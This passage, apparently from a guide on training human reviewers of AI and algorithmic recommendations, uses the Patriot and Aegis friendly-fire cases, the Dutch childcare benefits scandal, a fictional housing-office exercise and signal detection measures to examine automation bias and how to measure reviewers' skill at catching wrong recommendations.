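Suppose reviewers in an overloaded office check 30% of the wrong recommendations, recognise half of the errors they check, and feel free to act on 80% of the errors they recognise. They catch 12% of the wrong recommendations (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). If training raises recognition from 50% to 80%, they catch 19.2%. In an office where reviewers check 90% of the wrong recommendations and can always act, the same training raises the catch rate from 45% to 72%.

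The critics are right that a course achieves little in a badly run office. But the same arithmetic shows that training achieves more once the office has fixed its workload and given reviewers real authority. Those two changes are not enough by themselves, since the second office still misses more than half the errors before the training.

The first Pakistani trial supports that last point. Its physicians had more than twelve minutes for each case and were free to ignore the advice. These conditions were better than most clinics offer, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. In the Berlin experiments, experiencing a failure beforehand did reduce errors, but those operators had unambiguous readings to check against.

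An office can test why its reviewers accept wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the tool's output and recording whether reviewers notice them. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff performance. With that risk in mind, an office could give reviewers the same planted errors twice, in different files, once during a normal shift and once with ample time. If reviewers catch the errors only when they have ample time, they need a smaller caseload. If they point out an error but accept the recommendation anyway, the manager should ask what they expected to happen if they overrode it. If they miss the error even with ample time, they need training, or the tool needs to show them better evidence.

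## Teaching past failures: Patriot missiles and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the years that followed, the Dutch tax authority drove tens of thousands of parents into debt by wrongly demanding that they repay childcare benefits, in some cases after a risk model had selected them for checks. Trainers can use both cases to show how human review fails. But official inquiries traced much of the harm to decisions that front-line staff could not change, and there is little evidence that learning about past failures helps reviewers prevent new ones.

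### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the task of destroying ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

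On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading for them. The crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

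The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists eight contributing factors. One was the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from all over the world and was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

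The Tornado also sent no IFF reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had lost power altogether, but the inquiry concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

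The crew also lacked their own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew's instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than focusing on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. Knowing this would have given them a reason to use more of the minute they had, although waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

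The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So the crew did what the Army had trained and authorised them to do.

Many writers present the Patriot shootings as a standard case of automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) agree, because the operators had noticed incorrect displays. But they also argue that automation bias requires evidence that contradicts the system, and that a mistake may not count as automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check. The British summary describes no contradicting evidence on the screen of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. If there was none, it is of little use to tell trainees that the crew should have trusted the computer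 less, because the crew needed another source of information or a reason to wait.

### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account of how Patriot missiles shot down the jet. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles.

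*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootings. By his account, units had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18.

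A trainer should keep the two accounts separate because they teach different lessons. The lesson of Central Command's account is that agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources go wrong independently. Suppose each of two batteries shows a false missile on one night in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same night about once in 10,000 nights, but if the same interference affects both, it could happen once in 100. In a benefits office, a risk score and a fraud alert may seem to confirm each other when both rely on the same outdated address.

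Hawley's account is about knowing what an action will trigger. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A caseworker could make a similar mistake by marking a file as "reviewed" without realizing that this also stopped the claimant's payments.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this a clear case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

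### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

The Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software", and that the largely automatic procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It also noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises.

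Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator looking at an alarm needs to know the 18% figure, because the 41,000 flights include all those that raised no alarm.

The same thing happens in offices. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags all 50, but it also flags 1% of the honest claims, or about 100, so about two in three flags are wrong. A reviewer who has heard only that the tool is "99% accurate" will expect nearly every flag to be right.

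The Army could have told the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado that many friendly aircraft would be flying and that identification friend or foe (IFF) often failed. Nobody could have told them the 18% figure, because their shooting was one of the two it was based on.

According to the Armed Forces Journal article, the Army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking, and criticised developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught operators to trust the system.

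### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, is technically similar to Patriot. Both can identify a target, recommend an engagement or fire by themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

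Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions. On the Navy's Aegis system, several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction and advises having as many aircraft as possible look at an unidentified contact.

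Following the Navy's manual might still not have saved the Tornado, because its rule is to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The Patriot crew had a minute, no reply and no aircraft they could send to look. Teaching people that a system can fail is not enough if the rule for doubtful cases leads to the same decision.

The Navy's emphasis on human judgement did not prevent a worse disaster. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Because the error was the crew's, teaching them to trust automation less would have made matters worse.

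Even this reading is open to dispute, because *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, attributes the *Vincennes* shooting partly to flaws in software development. The two positions may be compatible, since a system can calculate the right altitude and still display it in a way that a crew under attack misreads. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the shooting, so it doesn't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned.

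In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The crew ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the ship also narrowly missed a second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships that day, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the *Gettysburg* had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile.

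The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over without knowing that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. The returning jets appeared on the screens as unknown, and the sailors missed "multiple data points" that should have shown them the jets were friendly. A course taken months earlier could not have covered that night's fault, so reviewers need a notice of current faults at the start of each shift as well as training.

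In a summary reprinted by SeaWaves, the Navy blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up when they suspect a mistake. The Navy also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

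These incidents can't establish whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer, because there are only a few of them and the systems worked in different places against different threats. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training strongly affect how people use a system, and that neither approach removes the risk.

### The Dutch risk model

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours of childcare, and settles the difference later. Because these figures are estimates, honest parents often get them wrong.

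*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the risk-classification model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to choose which claims to check. The model learned from earlier claims and gave new ones a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. It was built to find incorrect claims, which aren't necessarily fraudulent, so an official who treated a high score as a sign of fraud was using the score for a purpose the model wasn't designed for.

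The model considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one could raise the score. Foreign citizens living lawfully in the country were entitled to the benefit, so citizenship did not determine whether a claim was valid. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

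Amnesty found that the officials who checked a flagged claim received no information about why the model had given it a high risk score. They had the file, but could not see whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or a foreign passport. Even a simple list of the model's inputs could have helped, because an official who saw citizenship on it could have asked what that had to do with the claim.

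Removing citizenship would not necessarily have solved the problem, since other inputs can be related to nationality, just as they can be to gender.

### Strict law and harsh enforcement

A high score led to a check but did not determine how much a family had to repay. In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee described an all-or-nothing approach to recovering benefits. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit.

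Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000 and was supposed to pay the remaining €2,000 herself. If she could document only €1,800 of that, she might have to repay all €10,000 over a €200 gap. An official who thought this absurd had little room to reduce the demand, because the tax authority held that the law required full repayment. The highest Dutch administrative court supported that interpretation until October 2019.

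The authority made matters worse when it collected the money. It classified some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often without good evidence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan. Families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Many of these families did not come to the authority's attention through the model. In 2014, a team looking for organised fraud suspected a childminding agency, so it stopped the benefits of all the agency's clients, hundreds of parents in total. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh.

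| Stage | What went wrong | Would removing the model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims to check | Foreign citizenship could raise the risk score | Only for claims the model selected |
| Checking a flagged claim | Officials did not know why the score was high | Only for claims the model selected |
| Deciding what to reclaim | A small gap could cost the whole year's benefit | No |
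| Collecting the debt | Some parents could not get an affordable repayment plan | No |

Better training for the officials would have helped mainly at the second stage. A well-trained official could have judged the documents on their own merits instead of treating the score as evidence. But if a receipt was missing, that official would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. A trainer who presents the scandal only as a case of a biased algorithm leaves out this rule, which did the most to turn a paperwork error into a ruinous debt.

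### Applying a failure to another tool

Few office reviewers will operate a missile system or handle Dutch childcare claims, so trainers have to connect each failure to the tool their reviewers use. The Dutch model predicted which claims were likely to be incorrect, but some people treated its scores as signs of fraud. To apply that lesson, a recruiter could ask whether a hiring tool predicts good work or only which applicants earlier managers chose. The Patriot crew lacked a wider view of the airspace, and a caseworker could look for a similar gap by listing the facts their tool doesn't receive. Dutch officials had neither the reasons for a score nor the power to reduce a demand. A reviewer could ask a manager for both kinds of support before difficult cases arise.

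Hindsight can make this exercise less useful, because trainees who already know that the symbol on the screen was a Tornado will find the crew's decision hard to understand. A trainer could stop the story before the launch, give the group one minute to decide whether to fire, and have them make the same decision for other alarms, most of them caused by real missiles.

A test that matched the war's proportions, with nine missiles and two aircraft among 11 alarms, would be demanding. A trainee who fires every time gets nine right. One who has heard about the Tornado and refuses every time saves both aircraft but lets nine missiles through. One who spares one aircraft but also holds fire on one missile gets nine right too. By the formula for useful review, the share of wrong alarms that trainees caught would have to be more than 4.5 times the share of right alarms they rejected. That formula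 treats shooting down an aircraft and letting a missile through as equally harmful, which the Army might not, especially if it feared that the missiles carried chemical weapons.

Another risk in teaching these cases is blaming the operator. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software, as *Machine Failing* recounts. A class that learns only the first account will conclude that being careful is enough to prevent such accidents.

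Blaming only the software can be just as misleading. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software reported money missing from local branches, and the authorities wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran them. Kahn and colleagues note that people accepted the software's figures even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. They quote a researcher who called the scandal a failure of management, not of technology.

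Teaching a past failure can also give trainees the impression that the problem has since been fixed. After 2003, the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent before Patriot fires. It also accepted that the system can be wrong, and the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot engagements. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that crew members still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Trainers should therefore explain what has changed since the failure, when it changed, and what has stayed the same.

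### Evidence that incident histories improve decisions

No published study seems to have compared the later decisions of AI reviewers who were taught about a past failure with those of reviewers who were not. Evidence from other fields is limited.

The most relevant experiment, reported in *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006), involved 59 firefighters. One group studied cases in which mistakes had serious consequences, and another studied the same incidents handled without mistakes. There was some evidence that the first group dealt better with new scenarios. This supports teaching failures alongside successes, but the study was small, had no untaught group for comparison, and measured performance in an exercise, not at real fires. It also didn't involve automated advice, so it can't show whether such stories make people reject good recommendations.

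Medicine has much more experience with the method. Hospitals hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and complications. But there is little evidence that attending them improves a doctor's later decisions. A hospital that discusses a death may also change its equipment or procedures, so the effect of the discussion itself is hard to isolate.

The Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like those of 2003, and trainees now also learn how to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when operators faced situations they had not seen before or trained for. There was no comparison group, so the new training may have prevented other errors. But his observation fits the Berlin findings that people who experienced one kind of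 failure did not become better at catching another, and that a warning alone had less effect than experience.

Hawley's team also tried a more ambitious approach, working with the Army's Air Defense School to give operators repeated, deliberate practice under expert instructors. The results were positive, according to the Armed Forces Journal article, which gives no figures. Afterwards, units could buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team had considered the most important part.

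On this evidence, a trainer can reasonably use an incident history to explain why reviewers must check a particular fact or report a particular fault. Reviewers still need to practise that check on new files, because being able to retell the story of the Tornado does not show that they can recognise a false alarm.

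## A fictional case exercise, worked through and scored

The exercise below gives reviewers new files to practise on. The author invented the exercise, including the housing office, its tool and the four households. Nobody has tested whether the exercise works.

### The office and its tool

The office helps tenants who may lose their homes. It has a small team of rent advisers, who spend three months with a household, sorting out benefit claims and agreeing repayment plans with the landlord. A housing officer decides which households get an adviser.

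The tool estimates the percentage chance that a household will lose its tenancy within 12 months, and recommends an adviser if the score is 40 or more. It uses rent payments, emergency grants, court orders and earlier tenancies. It never receives notes of phone calls, or any information about jobs or health. An explanation panel starts from the average household's score of 10 and lists the points that each input added or subtracted.

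Officers have one rule for overriding. They should offer an adviser if the household is at serious risk of losing its home and an adviser could realistically reduce that risk. The right decision is the one that best fits this rule and the facts in the file, whatever happens later. A household with a score of 48 has a slightly better than even chance of keeping its home, so keeping it wouldn't prove the recommendation wrong.

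| Household | Score and recommendation | Explanation panel | Notes in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Pike | 55, adviser | Average 10; four missed payments +25; arrears of £2,100 +15; earlier tenancy lost +5 | Her employer cut her hours in spring. She has not claimed a housing benefit that she probably qualifies for. |
| Mr Adeyemi | 6, no adviser | Average 10; no missed payments −3; nine years in the home −1 | He phoned on Monday. His employer has closed, and his savings will cover one more month's rent. |
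| Ms Rowe | 90, adviser | Average 10; court order to leave +82; no missed payments −2 | Her landlord is selling the building. She must leave in six weeks, and her solicitor says nothing can stop or delay the order. |
| Mr Doyle | 48, adviser | Average 10; payments arriving later each month +20; recent emergency grant +18 | He has a full-time job, owes no rent and says he is managing. A note on the second page says the grant paid last month's rent and he can't get another for two years. |

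Officers get the files in random order. They first write down a decision using only the notes and the rent account, then see the score and panel and decide again. The trainer then reveals the right decision.

The tool is right about Mrs Pike. An officer should check the missed payments against the rent account, then ask whether an adviser could help. The unclaimed benefit suggests one could. The trainer asks, "What did you check before you agreed?" and "Which fact would have changed your mind?" An officer who answers that the score was high enough has made the right decision without reviewing the file.

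The tool is wrong about Mr Adeyemi because it has no data on his job loss. The panel describes the calculation correctly, but the job loss can't affect it until he starts missing payments. The officer should override the tool and offer an adviser, who can start a benefit claim this month. The trainer asks which fact the tool never receives, and then, "Would you still override if his savings covered two years' rent?" The second question keeps officers from concluding that any lost job justifies an override.

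The prediction is sound because Ms Rowe will almost certainly lose her tenancy. But the officer has to decide whether a rent adviser could help her keep it, and no adviser can. The officer should reject the recommendation and refer her to the rehousing team the same day. The trainer asks, "What does the score of 90 predict?", "What are you deciding?" and "Would a score of 70 change your decision?" The answer to the last question should be no.

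**Mr Doyle.** The tool is right, though most officers would probably disagree at first because Mr Doyle has a salary and no arrears. His account is clear only because of a grant he can't get again, and his payments had been arriving later every month. The officer should accept the recommendation. The trainer asks what made the recommendation look wrong and why the account is clear.

For scoring, the recommendations for Mrs Pike and Mr Doyle count as right, and those for Mr Adeyemi and Ms Rowe as wrong. Ms Rowe's score is accurate, but following the recommendation would give her the wrong kind of help.

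### Why some right recommendations should look wrong

Ignoring the tool and trusting a first impression fails only on Mr Doyle's file. If the trainer leaves that file out, an officer who works this way will probably decide the other three correctly, and may leave the course believing that surprise is a good enough reason to override the tool.

The habit seems to be common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. They mostly kept their first answer either way, so the 80% figure doesn't show that they were good at catching the AI's errors. Disagreements in which the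 AI was right were also more common, making up 21% of all cases, compared with 13% for those in which it was wrong.

Trainees may not notice whether the tool has made their decisions better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their ranking but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. A trainer should therefore go through both of an officer's decisions with them, because asking whether the tool helped would reveal little.

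The proportion of wrong recommendations in the practice files also matters. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* is about an online game that teaches people to recognise fake news. It cites evidence that the game raised players' ratings of true items when a test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. Officers who practise on files with mostly wrong recommendations might likewise learn to distrust every recommendation.

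### Separating skill from suspicion

With enough files, a trainer can work out each officer's catch rate, H, and false override rate, F. If both rise after a course, it isn't obvious whether the officer has become better at recognising errors or just overrides more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, can help separate the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

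Imagine that each recommendation causes the officer a certain amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, and some right recommendations cause more doubt than some wrong ones. The officer overrides whenever the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average doubt for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

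d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

If an officer overrides 30% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76. An officer who overrode at random would have a d' of 0. The criterion is (0.52 + 1.28) / 2 = 0.90, and a positive value means the officer is reluctant to override.

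The table compares this officer's results with those of two imaginary courses. The last column uses the accuracy formula for review and assumes a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

| Officer | H | F | d' | c | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 840 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 870 |
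| After a course that only breeds suspicion | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 752 |

One course doubled the officer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, as measured by d', while the other left it almost unchanged. A trainer who counted only the errors caught would consider both courses a success. The criterion fell after both, so the change in criterion alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

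Even the better course leaves the officer below the 900 right decisions that the tool would make alone, because their threshold for overriding is too low. If the same officer overrode only when much surer, with c at about 1.43, they would catch only 25% of the errors but reject just 1.4% of the right recommendations, and would make about 913 right decisions. Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own model, in which the best threshold depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. A lower threshold makes sense if missing an error does more harm than rejecting good advice. Officers therefore need to practise recognising errors, and to know how often the tool is wrong and which mistakes the office considers worse.

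The formula for d' assumes that doubt varies equally for right and wrong recommendations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption can mislead. They asked 31 professional airport screeners to inspect X-ray images as usual and then to call for a bag search more readily. The screeners' d' fell, although the new instruction had presumably not made them worse at seeing weapons. One likely reason is that some weapons are much easier to recognise than others, so the evidence varies more for bags that contain a weapon than for bags that don't.

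The same could be true of wrong recommendations, since some errors are obvious and others are subtle. An alternative measure allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of doubt for right recommendations divided by the spread for wrong ones. With s = 1 the result is the ordinary d'. With s = 0.5, close to what Sterchi and colleagues found for baggage, the officer scores 0.15 before training, 1.13 after the course that improves discrimination, and 0.49 after the course that makes the officer more suspicious. On this measure even the second course improves discrimination, although the officer makes 88 fewer right decisions in 1,000 after it than before. A trainer should therefore start with H and F, as the researchers recommend, and use d' to help interpret them.

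### Courses that taught discrimination, and courses that taught doubt

Real courses have produced both patterns. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 American intelligence analysts on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged about 40 images, took a 30-minute session on typical flaws in generated images, and then judged about 40 others. Their d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and c did not change significantly.

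The session included 50 generated images and seven real ones. The real ones also had flaws, such as marks left by file compression, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. Mr Doyle's file has the same purpose.

Kamali and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to real images, on which they report an improvement of 14.2 percentage points, but that figure mostly reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Averaging their published results over both orders of presentation gives gains of roughly 3 points on real images and 8 on generated ones, which agrees with their d' and c. Every analyst took the course, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, the analysts apparently did not become more suspicious of real photographs. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which the paper cites, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly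 20 points but lowered it by 5 on real ones.

Researchers disagree about whether training against misinformation helps people tell true news from false or only makes them more sceptical of all news. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe an earlier reanalysis, by two of them, of all the available data on the fake-news game. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering videos as well as games, and found better discrimination and no increase in general scepticism. A housing office can't predict the effect of its own course from either result, so it needs to measure both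 discrimination and general scepticism.

One of the two exceptions also shows how a test can make a course look more effective than it is. Iyengar and colleagues showed all their participants one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and discrimination improved clearly. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in reverse order, they found no significant change overall. The second set in the original study may have been easier, although Seabrooke's study was also much smaller. A trainer with two sets of files should likewise start half the officers on one set and half on the other.

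### How many files a score needs

Four files are enough for a discussion but far too few for a score. An officer who gets all of them right has H = 1 and F = 0, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction:

adjusted rate = (number of overrides + 0.5) / (number of files + 1)

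The perfect officer then has an H of 2.5 / 3 and an F of 0.5 / 3, which gives a d' of 1.93. If the same officer had missed only Mr Adeyemi's lost job, d' would be half that, 0.97.

With 40 files, half of them wrong, an officer whose true d' is 0.76 could score from about −0.2 to 1.7. With 128 files, the number Sterchi and colleagues used, the margin of error is still about 0.5 either way. These calculations are rough, but an office shouldn't rank individual officers on a morning's test. It can learn much more about the course. If 30 similar officers each decide 40 files, the margin of error on their average d' is under 0.2, small enough to detect the improvement in the table.

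Before-and-after scores also can't show whether an improvement came from the course or from ordinary experience. To find out, an office could train a randomly chosen half of its officers first, test everyone, and then train the rest.

### Known errors in the live queue

Officers who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual. Airports deal with this by planting false threats in ordinary work, a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then finds out whether they spotted it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many airports working under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below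 a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

The planted threats have to look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats, but they may have caught some of them by recognising the images as fake. In a housing office, reviewers might recognise an invented file because it has only one page of notes or mentions the lost job in the first line.

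The detection rate also measures only H, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. An office that copies the method should therefore also plant correct recommendations that look wrong, or have a second officer check a sample of real overrides.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's output worse and watches whether the user follows it. They recommend five steps:

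1. Decide what kind of mistake to introduce.
2. Assess the risk of harm.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for side effects, such as anxious staff or new distrust of good advice.
5. Correct any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning.

One example is software that drafts doctors' emails to patients, with a planted error in one email in every thousand. The system would block that email if the doctor approved it. A housing office needs the same protection, because a tenant could lose needed help if the office secretly changed their real recommendation to "no adviser" and the officer agreed. Planting a complete invented file is safer, provided the system can't assign an adviser's time to it.

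Hunter and colleagues use the narrower definition of over-reliance, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made without the tool. In the practice exercise, officers write down their decisions before seeing the tool's output, and these decisions can help identify those mistakes.

If one file in a thousand is planted, an officer who reviews 4,000 files a year would see four, too few to be fair grounds for discipline. A team of 25 would see 100 between them, enough to estimate a catch rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points. The drills can therefore show whether the team is improving.

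Reliance drills also lack direct evidence. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with at least 150 medical students but reported no results. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention the drills as one suggested way to monitor over-reliance, but caution that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the task, users and setting.

### From practice files to daily work

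Half the recommendations in the exercise are wrong, compared with perhaps one in ten in the live queue. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less willing to report one. An officer who catches 60% of the errors in a classroom may therefore catch a smaller share at work, even if they have forgotten none of their training. Practice sets with a realistic error rate would show how large the drop is, but they would need many more files to include enough errors.

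Over months of using a tool, officers might also become complacent, grow tired of alerts, or learn when the tool is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with such changes. They recommend starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people. Suppose some officers have used the housing tool since January and others first get it in June. Comparing the two groups' decisions in June shows the effect of getting used to it. If the office also takes the tool away from some of the January group, comparing them with officers who never had it shows whether they have lost or gained skill.

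The office could test its training in a similar way, by giving officers new files after one, three and six months. Reusing Mr Doyle's file would only test their memory of his case.

If d' stays low despite training, the office could have a person and the AI judge each case separately, and have a second person, also without seeing the AI's answer, decide when they disagree. Berger and colleagues calculated that this would be more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also worse at stopping the AI's errors, because the second person often made the same mistake, so an office that mainly fears those errors might not want it.

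### Files without an agreed answer

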